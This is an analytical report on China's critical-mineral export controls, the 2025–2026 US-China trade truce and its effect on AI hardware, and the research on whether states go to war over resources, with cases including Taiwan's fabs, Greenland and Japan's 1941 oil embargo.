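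China's commerce ministry described controls on dual-use goods as normal international practice, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Ministry of Commerce*. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, emphasized that the rules strengthened China's position just before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The main provisions on foreign-made goods were to take effect on December 1, leaving about seven weeks to negotiate.

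### What Washington conceded

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists what each government would do.

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Cut 10 percentage points from the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl | Suspend the October export controls |
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year | Issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
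| Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for one year | End investigations of American chip companies |
| Keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold | Buy soybeans, suspend retaliatory tariffs and curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |

China seems to have used minerals successfully to reverse new American measures, but with much less success against established ones. The Affiliates Rule had been in effect for about six weeks when Washington suspended it. The chip-design restrictions that Washington lifted in July were about a month old, and the H20 restriction dated from April. But the core controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, in place since 2022, remained in force throughout.

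The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that an economic tool should be judged against its alternatives. China's main alternative was to raise its own tariffs, but it buys far less from the United States than it sells there. Export controls on minerals did China little harm and hurt American manufacturers within weeks, so they were probably its best option even though they achieved only part of what it wanted.

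The table below compares three of the episodes with the conditions for success.

| Condition | Japan, 2010 | Gallium ban on the US, December 2024 | Rare-earth licenses, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow substitution | For magnets, but not for polishing or catalysts | For lasers, but less so for power supplies | Yes, for heat-resistant magnets |
| Little leakage | No | Doubtful | Yes, at first |
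| Bearable cost to the sender | Yes | Yes | Yes in lost sales |
| Limited retaliation | At first; a WTO case followed | Yes | No: software, engine parts and ethane |
| Result | Captain released, perhaps for other reasons | No visible concession for 11 months | American concessions within three months |

The April controls met most of the conditions for putting pressure on buyers. They produced the quickest visible concessions but also the strongest retaliation. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since tariffs were also changing in 2025.

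The White House was too optimistic when it said that the general licenses amounted to "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China again promised to address American concerns, this time about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium and about restrictions on rare-earth processing equipment, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

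*Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China exported more magnets in the six months after the truce than in any of the previous four years, but divided them unevenly among its trading partners. Differences in demand may explain some of the unevenness, but it is also what one would expect if officials used export licenses to favor some countries over others.

### The price gap between China and Europe

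In the spring of 2026, dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. If companies could export freely, traders would buy these metals in China and sell them in Europe until the price gap only covered transport, duties and their profit. A gap this wide is therefore good evidence that the export licenses restrict supply.

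The price gap also makes smuggling attractive. Anyone who gets $100 worth of dysprosium out of China can sell it for about $500 in Europe. The gap helps Chinese manufacturers too, because dysprosium that costs a magnet maker $10 in China would cost $50 in Europe. Even if Beijing never made another demand, the controls would give foreign customers a reason to buy finished magnets from China.

The wide gap between Chinese and European gallium prices doesn't prove that European factories are running out of the metal. AI hardware makers can easily afford gallium at five times the Chinese price. Delays in approving export licenses are a greater danger to them than high prices, and price indexes don't measure those delays.

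### The position in December 2026

Both governments let the truce continue in November 2026, but only for about two months. China's suspension of the October 2025 rules now lasts until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, extended its own suspension to the same date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If either side lets its measure return that day, the other can do the same.

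China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States has a separate deadline of January 27. The suspension never covered the licensing of seven rare earths, which, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), was still in force on December 1.

| Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licenses for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
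| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter graphite checks (December 2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from November 10, but exporters must apply for licenses |
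| Chinese rules on foreign-made goods, five more rare earths, processing technology and battery materials (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| American limits on AI chips for five more countries and on remote access (November 2026) | In force |

China has extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Under new American limits, exporters have needed licenses since November 19 to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies there. Data centers also need licenses to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final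 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy.

According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the restrictions. A week later, the ministry still extended its suspension of the gallium ban, possibly to protect the truce or to save the threat for January.

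Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 without settling their differences over chips and export controls. They expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Scott Kennedy of CSIS thought they might negotiate right up to the January deadline, and said the main issue between the two countries had moved from tariffs to export controls (quoted in Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

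### Does AI increase the leverage?

The case that it does starts with the value of computing power. Worldwide chip sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about a thousand times the value of a year's gallium output at American import prices. A government that withholds a small amount of metal might be able to hold up an enormous investment. Suppose a $30 billion data center is complete except for its optical links, and a shortage of laser materials delays it by three months. If money costs the owner 10 percent a year, the delay costs:

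$30 billion × 0.10 × (3 ÷ 12) = $750 million

That is more than the world's gallium output is worth in a year. A government that believes it is in a race to build the best AI might put the cost of a three-month delay much higher.

But owners of expensive hardware also have the means to protect themselves. Companies that stand to lose $750 million can afford a stockpile, a second supplier, or whatever price a trader asks. The small quantities also help, because a few hundred kilograms of metal are much easier to store, fly in or smuggle than a shipload of oil. The threat to AI is most serious for goods that buyers can't easily store or requalify, such as specialized magnets, targets and laser wafers.

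So far, mineral controls have visibly hurt carmakers more than AI companies. Chip sales have grown rapidly while the controls have been in force, and no major AI project is known to have stopped for lack of Chinese gallium or rare earths. China's leverage did not depend on AI in 2010, and China would probably still have had plenty of leverage in 2025 without AI.

AI has had a clearer effect on what China wants in return. As AI becomes more valuable, China loses more by going without the best processors and has more reason to use its mineral leverage to get them. This also strengthens Washington's bargaining position, because American companies design most of those processors. In 2025 the two governments bargained over the H20, chip-design software and the Affiliates Rule, all of which affect China's access to chips.

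China has also begun to restrict companies closer to AI's supply chain. In July 2026, it barred dual-use exports to 14 European entities, the day after the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war in Ukraine. The European entities included InPACT, a French maker of indium phosphide wafers, and III-V Lab, a French research laboratory for compound semiconductors, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). Several others make weapons or infrared detectors, so China may have been targeting defense more than data centers.

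### How quickly leverage wears out

Each cutoff gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Japan reduced its dependence on China after 2010, and since 2023 rich countries have promised far more public money for critical minerals. Rare-earth refining, where China has used its leverage most openly, has already become slightly less concentrated.

Diversification is slow. If countries other than China supplied 10 percent of the world's refined rare earths and gained 3 percentage points a year, they would need more than 13 years to reach half. Progress can also reverse, as it did when prices fell after 2011 and the owner of the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt. Suspending export controls can have the same effect as a price cut, because a new refinery is harder to finance when cheap Chinese material is available again.

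China can also use its controls to slow other countries' efforts to replace it as a supplier. In June 2026 it barred dual-use exports to ten American companies, including USA Rare Earth and MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine. China was retaliating for a US list of companies that Washington links to the Chinese military. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the effect on China's magnet exports as largely symbolic but predicts higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects. The October 2025 rules also covered the processing equipment and technology that countries need in order to end their dependence on Chinese refineries.

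A supplier that expects its leverage to fade has some reason to use it soon, but also a reason to hold back, because an actual cutoff frightens buyers and investors more than a threat does. Suspending a rule for two months at a time maintains the threat without raising prices abroad, so it may be the least damaging way for China to preserve its position.

Japan has had longer than any other country to prepare for Chinese export controls. It has financed a mine in Australia, built public stockpiles and learned to make magnets with less dysprosium, yet it still depends on China for much of its supply of rare earths. In February 2026, China put 20 Japanese entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for dual-use exports as part of a campaign against what it calls Japan's remilitarization. In *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, Wong and Jennings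 report growing fears of a broader ban.

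## Would a state go to war to seize minerals?

States have fought over minerals before. In the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), Chile captured Bolivian and Peruvian land that held guano and nitrate, both valuable fertilizers. The victory increased Chile's treasury by 900 percent, according to *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011). Chuquicamata, one of the world's largest copper mines, lies in the land taken from Bolivia.

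The argument that a state might do the same for AI minerals has four premises:

1. The mineral is very valuable to the attacker.
2. The attacker's army can capture it.
3. The attacker can go on producing it afterward.
4. All of this costs less than buying the mineral.

The fourth premise looks false for copper. The 512,000 tons that the IEA expects new data centers to need in 2030 would cost about $6.9 billion at the July 2026 price. The United States spent at least $800 billion on military operations in Iraq after 2003, enough to buy that much copper every year for more than a century. A war for gallium makes even less sense, since the world's annual output sells for about half a billion dollars. But price can understate what a mineral is worth to its users, and a seller can refuse to sell.

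### When war would pay more than trade

Morelli and Rohner (2023), in *Natural resources and conflict*, use a simple model of the choice. A resource is worth *R*, and a challenger already gets a share *α* of that value in peacetime. If it goes to war, it wins the whole resource with probability *p* and loses its share with probability *q*. Otherwise the fighting changes nothing. War pays if:

cost of war < *R* × [*p* − (*p* + *q*) × *α*]

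A challenger might have a 50 percent chance of winning a war over a $10 billion deposit and a 20 percent chance of losing. If it now gets 10 percent of the deposit's value, war pays as long as it costs less than $4.3 billion. If it already gets 60 percent, the limit drops to $800 million.

Buyers often pay much less for a mineral than it is worth to them, so trade gives them a large share of its value. American industry pays about $11 million a year for gallium metal, while losing Chinese gallium would cost the economy an estimated $1.4 billion. American users therefore get about 99 percent of the value as long as China keeps selling. With the same odds of victory and defeat, the formula gives a negative number, so war would leave the United States worse off even if fighting were free. An embargo would change this by reducing the buyer's share to almost nothing.

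The model also treats ore differently from industry, because fighting can wreck factories but usually leaves ore in the ground unharmed. A richer deposit therefore makes war more tempting, while a more valuable factory also increases the losses that war could cause.

Scarcity can make a mineral more tempting to seize. Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) show that whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the remaining half is worth twice as much as the whole supply was. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises only about 41 percent, so the remaining half is worth less than the whole supply was.

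In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a resource-poor country buys from a resource-rich one and can invade it at any time. When demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), as it is for many resources, the remaining stock becomes more valuable as mining companies use it up, so the buyer has a growing reason to invade. No single company takes this into account, because its own sales barely affect the risk. Companies that expect a war also extract faster, to sell what they can before they lose it, and this brings the war closer. Acemoglu and colleagues call this process "the unraveling of peace".

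The seller's government can sometimes prevent war by limiting extraction. But it can't promise to offer good terms forever, so the buyer has to stay armed to keep getting them. If staying armed costs enough, the buyer may prefer to fight once instead.

Chipmakers' demand for gallium or helium is very inelastic in the short run, which fits the model. But the model assumes a single seller with a stock that is running out, whereas gallium is plentiful and buyers lack refineries. Demand also becomes more elastic over a few years, as buyers find substitutes and other suppliers, and an army might need that long to win a war and repair the damage.

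### Oil fields near borders

The best statistical evidence that states fight over resources comes from Caselli, Morelli and Rohner's *The geography of interstate resource wars* (2015). They reasoned that an army can more easily reach and hold an oil field near the border, so if countries fight to capture oil, they should fight more often when the oil is near the border. Oil could also cause wars by paying for weapons, but then its distance from the border wouldn't matter.

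*The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, a working paper by Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), covers 606 pairs of countries from 1946 on. The countries in each pair share a border or have no more than 400 miles of water between them. For each pair and year, the economists measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from the other country, and checked whether the two had used force against each other, from a clash or a seizure to a full war. They controlled for population, income, military strength, democracy, trade and alliances, and for lasting differences between countries, such as a tendency to fight all neighbors.

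| Where the oil is | Chance of fighting in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, far from the border | About the same as with no oil |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

The effect fades quickly with distance. The paper's estimates imply that if only one country has oil and the nearest field is 100 kilometers from the border, the risk is about 5.8 percent, half of what it would be if the field were at the border. Wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths follow a similar pattern. The average pair has a 0.4 percent chance of such a war each year, compared with 2.6 percent when only one country has oil and the oil is at the border.

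The results held up when Caselli and colleagues left out Israel or looked only at oil discovered after the border was settled. But in an important test that compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant. The test had little power because few pairs had a relevant oil discovery or border change, but it leaves open the possibility that some pairs with oil near the border were hostile for other reasons.

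### Oil wars that were about something else

Between 1912 and 2010, countries fought 180 times over places that had oil or gas, or were thought to (Meierding, 2020, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*). The political scientist Emily Meierding examined why they fought and found no "classic oil wars", meaning severe conflicts that countries fought to obtain oil.

| Category | Meaning | Cases, 1912–2010 |
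|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A major war to obtain oil | None |
| Oil gambit | A desperate state seizes oil because it believes its survival is at stake | One: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 |
| Oil campaign | An attack on oil-rich territory during a war that began for other reasons | A few, including Germany's drive into the Caucasus and Japan's into the Dutch East Indies |
| Oil spat | A brief, mild clash over oil | Just under 20 |

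In the other conflicts, countries fought in places with oil, but mainly for other reasons, such as regional dominance, national pride or domestic politics. None of the minor clashes over oil grew into a larger war.

Meierding argues that countries avoid wars for oil because the difficulties of seizing and exploiting it outweigh the benefits. The attacker has to invade, which may damage the wells, and then occupy territory where the population is hostile. Other countries may respond with sanctions or force, as they did after Iraq took Kuwait. Foreign companies may then refuse to invest in the captured fields. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book *The Oil Wars Myth*, she adds that countries avoided such wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145.

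Meierding's findings are somewhat less reassuring about minerals. Gold, spices, salt and iron did inspire conquest between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. She thinks oil came too late to do the same, because by 1912 nationalism made occupation harder and other states were more likely to punish conquest. Anyone who tried to seize a copper mine today would face the same obstacles. Oil fields need more equipment and foreign capital than guano digging did, but so do modern copper mines.

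Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, links far more wars to oil. In *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (2013), he estimates that oil contributed to between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973. But conquest is only one of his eight routes from oil to conflict. Oil money can protect aggressive leaders from opposition at home, pay for insurgencies, or turn a civil war into an international one. States may also fight over shipping routes, or to stop a rival from dominating the market. He also lists resentment of foreign oil workers, which helps extremists recruit, and competition for a supplier's favor, which keeps importers from cooperating on security.

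Few of these routes to war apply as well to AI minerals. Gallium revenue is too small to fund an aggressive foreign policy, though copper revenue is large enough to matter to a government. Disruption to shipping is more of a concern, since the 2026 war in the Gulf cut off much of the world's helium even though nobody was fighting for it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Caselli and colleagues disagree with Meierding less than their conclusions suggest. Caselli and colleagues count clashes as well as wars, and Meierding accepts that states sometimes clash over oil. Colgan also thinks the danger of wars to capture oil is exaggerated. The main disagreements are over whether oil makes a major war more likely and whether a war with several causes should count as a resource war.

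Whether Iraq's invasion of Kuwait counts as a resource war depends on the definition. Iraq was in debt and wanted Kuwait to pump less oil to raise prices. Meierding argues from captured Iraqi records that Saddam Hussein invaded out of fear, because he believed Washington was behind the crisis and would try to overthrow him. That may be right, but he also hoped that controlling Kuwait's oil would save his government. If a resource war is one in which gaining a resource is a main aim, the invasion probably qualifies.

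Each method also has limits. A statistical link doesn't explain why leaders chose to fight, and studying only the conflicts that happened can't show whether the same countries would have fought if the disputed land had held no resources. A war may have several causes and still not have happened without oil. Overall, the evidence suggests that resources close to a hostile neighbor modestly raise the risk of conflict, mostly of smaller clashes. There is little evidence that a great power would cross an ocean to capture a mine.

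That conclusion is even stronger for the minerals used in AI hardware, because the countries that most need them seldom border the deposits. Northern Myanmar's heavy rare earths are close to China, but China has bought them without conquering the territory.

*Crude Calculations* (2021) offers another reason why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones that have easily extractable wealth. A more productive country gives up more when it spends people and money on conquest, because the engineers it sends to occupy a mine could have been designing chips.

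### Can a conqueror run a modern industry?

An attacker who wins still has to put the captured territory to use. Liberman (1996) concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* that ruthless occupiers could force industrial societies to work for them, based on cases including Nazi rule over western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Many scholars had assumed that strikes, sabotage and resistance would make this impossible in a modern society.

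Liberman's claim is narrower than it sounds because his calculations leave out the costs of war and foreign retaliation, as Brooks (1999) points out in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. Liberman accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay once these costs are included. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, gives two examples of how large they can be: Japan's expansion led to war with the much stronger United States, and Soviet domination of eastern Europe helped create NATO.

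Brooks also doubts some of the evidence. Countries that are easy to conquer may be easy to occupy for the same reasons, so France under the Nazis is weak evidence of what would have happened in Britain. The Soviet case, the only one after 1945, looks like a failure, since a 1988 report estimated that Moscow was subsidizing its eastern European allies by $17 billion a year.

Brooks argues that advanced industries have become less worth capturing, even if the occupied population obeys. Companies buy parts from many countries, so an invader may capture only one stage of production. In his example, a captured car transmission factory still has some value, but the invader has to make or buy every other part of the car, or sell the transmissions to a carmaker. The carmaker will probably look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the plant, which soon becomes outdated.

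Industries that rely on innovation also lose value under occupation in other ways. Investors won't risk money where an occupier might confiscate it. Skilled workers can leave, and those who stay are harder to supervise, since a guard can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or avoiding work. Brooks presents these as logical arguments rather than measured effects and considers none of them decisive alone, but together they apply very well to chipmaking.

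### Mines, refineries and fabs

For AI hardware, an attacker's prospects worsen at each stage from ore to chip.

| Target | Could an army capture it intact? | Could the attacker use it? | Would it beat buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine in Chile | Ore yes; power lines and machinery perhaps | Yes, with engineers, power, a port and willing buyers | No, while other countries sell copper |
| Gallium plant in China | Only by defeating a nuclear power | Only with a working alumina refinery and experienced staff | No |
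| Advanced fab in Taiwan | Very unlikely | Not for long without foreign parts and support | No |

Copper is the mineral most comparable to oil. Chile's output is worth about $70 billion a year before mining costs, and the ore would survive a war. But copper also has the most alternative suppliers. Gallium has hardly any suppliers outside China, but China has nuclear weapons, and building a gallium refinery would be much cheaper than going to war.

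Seizing Congo's cobalt mines would probably gain a state little, even though Congo has a weak government and produces most of the world's supply. China gets most of that cobalt by buying it and owning mines. A Western country that captured the mines would still need somewhere to refine the ore.

An attacker that only wants to keep a rival from using a mine or a fab doesn't need to be able to run it. Colgan's market-domination route works this way. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 partly to keep it from controlling too much oil, rather than to take Kuwait's oil for itself. But blockades, sabotage and air strikes can also cut off a rival's supply, and they are usually less demanding than occupation.

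### Greenland

Greenland has large rare-earth deposits but had no rare-earth mine in January 2025, when Donald Trump refused to rule out taking the island by force. Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser, emphasized minerals that month as a reason for wanting Greenland, but Trump said in December 2025 that the United States needed it for national security, not minerals. European troops flew to Greenland in early 2026 to deter an American attack, according to Global Rift's *Greenland Said Yes to America. The Arctic Contest Is Just Beginning* (2026).

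The United States, Denmark and Greenland avoided war and, on September 22, 2026, signed an agreement expanding a 1951 defense treaty. It gives the United States new bases, free movement through Greenland's airspace and waters, and a veto over any non-NATO military presence, with no end date. The Danish and Greenlandic parliaments approved it in November with no votes against.

Trump said the deal gave the United States "permanent control", while Denmark and Greenland said they had transferred no sovereignty (Mehdi, *Control without sovereignty*, 2026). Euronews also rejects the idea of a takeover in *No, Greenland isn't being handed over to Trump* (2026). Three weeks after the signing, Trump announced that "massive" oil, gas and mineral exploration was about to begin (CBS News, *Trump says "massive" oil, gas and mineral exploration in Greenland*, 2026).

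That announcement is weak evidence that minerals were the main motive. Meierding notes that leaders have a reason to promise resources because voters may hope to share the wealth. The terms Washington obtained are mostly military, which fits the security explanation better. Minerals may still have made the island more attractive.

Greenland should also have been an unusually tempting target. Colgan expects resource wars mainly at sea or in places with few people, where an occupier doesn't have to control a hostile population, and Greenland has fewer than 60,000 inhabitants. But an invasion would have meant attacking a NATO ally for deposits that companies could apply to mine under license. The episode shows that a powerful state may threaten an ally over territory that contains minerals, but not that the United States would have fought for the minerals.

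### Ukraine

Ukraine has lithium, graphite, titanium and other minerals, and Russian troops have captured some of the deposits, but this does not show that Russia invaded to get them. Vladimir Putin justified the 2022 invasion by pointing to NATO's expansion and claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia also has plenty of minerals of its own, and its first big offensive was aimed at Kyiv rather than the main lithium deposits farther south and east.

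Mariupol, where the neon producer Ingas was based, also illustrates Brooks's point about captured industry. Russia took the city after a siege that wrecked its two big steelworks, and there is no sign that Ingas has returned to the world market.

The mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States came out of bargaining rather than conquest. In 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to develop Ukraine's resources with its allies, partly to give them a reason to keep supporting the country. Trump then demanded $500 billion worth of minerals in return for American aid. The two presidents were due to sign a deal in February 2025, but they quarreled in public instead, and the United States briefly suspended military aid.

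Under the agreement that the United States and Ukraine signed on April 30, 2025, Ukraine keeps ownership of its minerals and pays half of the state's revenue from new resource licenses into a joint investment fund. The United States used Ukraine's need for weapons to get better access to those minerals, which is closer to coercion than to a resource war. The agreement won't supply AI hardware makers soon, because Ukraine had no working rare-earth mine in 2025.

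### Taiwan

Taiwan's chip plants are worth far more than any mine that supplies them. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government think tank, said China would have to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The remark was not government policy, and China would still want Taiwan if the plants closed. The Communist Party has claimed the island since it took power in 1949, 38 years before TSMC was founded.

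The fabs would be very hard to use after an invasion. Even if no missile hit them, vibration, dust or a loss of power could stop their machines. They also need spare parts, software and technicians from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whose governments already restrict such exports to China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV lithography machines, can reportedly disable them remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

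Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but his reasoning is consistent with what is known about fabs. China could probably keep some older production lines running and learn from the equipment and any engineers who stayed. The most advanced lines, which make AI processors, would fail first.

For China, denying Taiwan's chips to the United States is a more plausible military aim than using them. American companies buy most of TSMC's AI processors, and TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace only part of the supply. But Chinese electronics factories also rely on Taiwanese chips, so China would lose them too. Chinese leaders might accept that loss if they thought the United States was about to win a decisive lead in AI. There is no public evidence that they are planning a war for this reason.

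The fabs could also affect whether other countries join a war over Taiwan. The United States has more reason to defend the island if losing it would cut off most of the world's advanced processors, much as oil gave it more reason to defend Kuwait. The prospect of American intervention may deter China from attacking, but intervention could also turn a war over Taiwan's political status into a much larger one.

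## Embargoes and the fear of being cut off as causes of war

Japan attacked American and British territory in December 1941, about four months after the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off its oil. Many Japanese leaders expected to lose a long war with the United States. They wanted the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but those oil fields were not worth a war with the world's largest economy.

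A state that fears an embargo may go to war over a resource even if it would lose more than the resource is worth, because it expects to be worse off still if it does nothing. Greed alone would not justify such a war. A government will choose war out of this fear only if it depends heavily on a good, expects to lose access to it, sees no replacement arriving in time, and believes that force would help. If any of these conditions is missing, it has good reason to bargain or find another supplier instead.

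### Trade expectations

Liberal theorists argue that trade discourages war because both sides would lose by fighting. Realists answer that trade makes countries vulnerable, so they may fight for control of what they need. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to last. His *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) points out that Germany and Japan depended more on trade in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, but sought war only in the later period.

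Copeland expanded this idea, which he calls trade-expectations theory, in a 2015 book with the same title. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues debated the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). In Copeland's example, a country that produces 100 units without trade can produce 110 with it. But trade leads the country to specialize, so if it lost that trade, its output would fall to 85. Its dependence is the full 25-unit drop, not just the 10 units it gained.

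If leaders think trade will continue with probability *p*, they can expect:

output in peace = 110 × *p* + 85 × (1 − *p*)

Suppose they believe a war would leave them with 95 units. Peace then looks better as long as *p* is above 40 percent. At 90 percent they expect 107.5 units from peace, and at 20 percent they expect only 90. War looks better only in the second case, although the country is equally dependent in both.

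Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that a country could undo its specialization and get back to 100, and that the theory doesn't specify how far ahead leaders look. Copeland replied that rivals would keep growing in the meantime, so a country that took five years to recover could still end up dangerously weak.

Benjamin Fordham's objection to Copeland's choice of cases is harder to answer. Copeland covered 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for his theory in 86.7 percent of cases, but every period included or ended in a great-power crisis or war. Fordham noted that this leaves out peaceful relationships, such as the one between the United States and Britain after 1896, in which trade may have helped keep the peace. Copeland's cases can therefore show how fear of losing trade contributed to some wars, but not how often that fear leads to war.

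### Coercive vulnerability

Oil embargoes usually leak, because a buyer refused by one country can buy from another. Kelanic argues in *Black Gold and Blackmail* that great powers fear them anyway because an enemy navy can stop the tankers, whoever sold the oil. A country's "coercive vulnerability" depends on how far its own oil production falls short of its strategic needs and on how easily an enemy could block its imports.

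*The petroleum paradox* (Kelanic, 2016) describes three ways countries can prepare for being cut off from oil: becoming self-sufficient, keeping foreign oil in friendly hands, or taking direct control of it. Kelanic expects countries to try conquest only if they have both a large oil deficit and imports that are easy to block. Leaders in Copeland's account worry about long-term economic decline, while those in Kelanic's also worry that their armed forces will run out of fuel.

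Goldberg (2016), in *Article Review 64*, objects that Kelanic overlooks diversification, which western European countries relied on after the Second World War. He also argues that convoys, rather than control of oil fields, protected Britain's supply in the First World War. Germany also fits Kelanic's argument poorly, since Soviet deliveries had helped keep its oil deficit moderate until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

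The theory fits minerals only partly. China dominates gallium production, so it can cut off a buyer without using its navy. But a country that loses a mineral usually has longer to respond than one that loses oil, because its existing equipment still works. A navy that runs out of gallium can go on using the radars it has, while one that runs out of fuel has to stay in port. The Diplomat's *The Geopolitics of Critical Minerals* (2025) similarly argues that a lithium shortage might prevent companies from building new electric cars, but the old ones would still run.

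### Japan's oil in 1940 and 1941

Japan produced only about a tenth of the oil it used. Roughly 80 percent came from the United States, and most of the rest from the Dutch East Indies. The navy had been stockpiling for years, and estimates of Japan's total stocks in 1941 range from about 43 million to just over 50 million barrels. Before the Pacific war, Japan used around 30 million barrels a year and produced about 3 million, including synthetic fuel. With 50 million barrels in storage, it could last:

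50 ÷ (30 − 3) ≈ 1.9 years

War would raise Japan's oil consumption to about 40 million barrels a year, and its reserves would then last only 1.4 years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor at the end of July 1941 that the oil would last two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war. The Dutch East Indies produced around 60 million barrels a year, twice what Japan used in peacetime.

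American pressure had grown in stages. In 1940 the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and then, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, scrap iron and steel. It kept selling Japan other oil, partly because President Franklin Roosevelt feared that a full embargo would send Japan into the Dutch East Indies. Japan tried to buy more oil from the Dutch, but the talks failed in June 1941. When Japan occupied southern Indochina in July, Roosevelt froze its assets in the United States. Officials then refused to release the frozen money for oil purchases, and Britain and the Dutch took similar steps. Historians still disagree over whether Roosevelt meant the freeze to stop all oil sales.

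From then on, every month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need in a war. Japanese planners also expected the United States to fight if Japan seized the Dutch oil fields, and the American-held Philippines lay close to the tanker route home, so they decided to attack the Americans first.

The United States and Japan were also arguing about China, so the embargo's timing alone does not show that it was decisive. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in November 1941 the United States demanded that it withdraw from both China and Indochina. Japan was willing to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, but not to give up its position in China. The historian Michael Barnhart argued in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) that the army's search for self-sufficiency had helped draw Japan into China, where the fighting made it more dependent on American supplies.

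Copeland argues that Japan would have attacked another country with or without the embargo, and that the embargo determined which one. In his account, Japan would have used any restored oil supply to attack the Soviet Union just as the Soviets needed all their forces to stop Hitler, so Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place, knowing they would lead Japan to attack to the south instead.

Shea asked why, if Japan feared losing its oil, it didn't attack before the embargo. Copeland answers that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy first and moved firmly toward war only in late November. Richard Maass, another reviewer, doubted that Japan's motives were mainly defensive, since its leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century. Fordham pointed to domestic politics, arguing that assassinations had helped to produce an uncompromising group of leaders and that different leaders might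 have decided otherwise.

The embargo explains well when Japan attacked and in which direction, but the war in China better explains why the two governments couldn't reach a deal. Japan could have had oil by withdrawing from China, but its leaders considered withdrawal worse than a war they would probably lose.

### Countries that lost supplies and did not fight

Japan was very vulnerable again in 1973, when Arab producers cut output and halted oil exports to the United States and the Netherlands. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, Japan produced only about 7 percent of the energy it used, and the price of crude rose from about $3 to $12 a barrel within months. The Japanese government called on Israel to withdraw from occupied Arab territory, and Arab producers spared Japan further cuts. Over the following years, Japan conserved energy, built nuclear and gas power plants, and set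 up public oil stockpiles.

The European Union had a similar experience with gas. Before the invasion of Ukraine, it got about 40 percent of its gas from Russia (Copeland 2022, *When Trade Leads to War*). Russia then cut most of its pipeline deliveries. European countries paid very high prices for liquefied gas from elsewhere and used less gas overall, but none attacked Russia to restore the supply.

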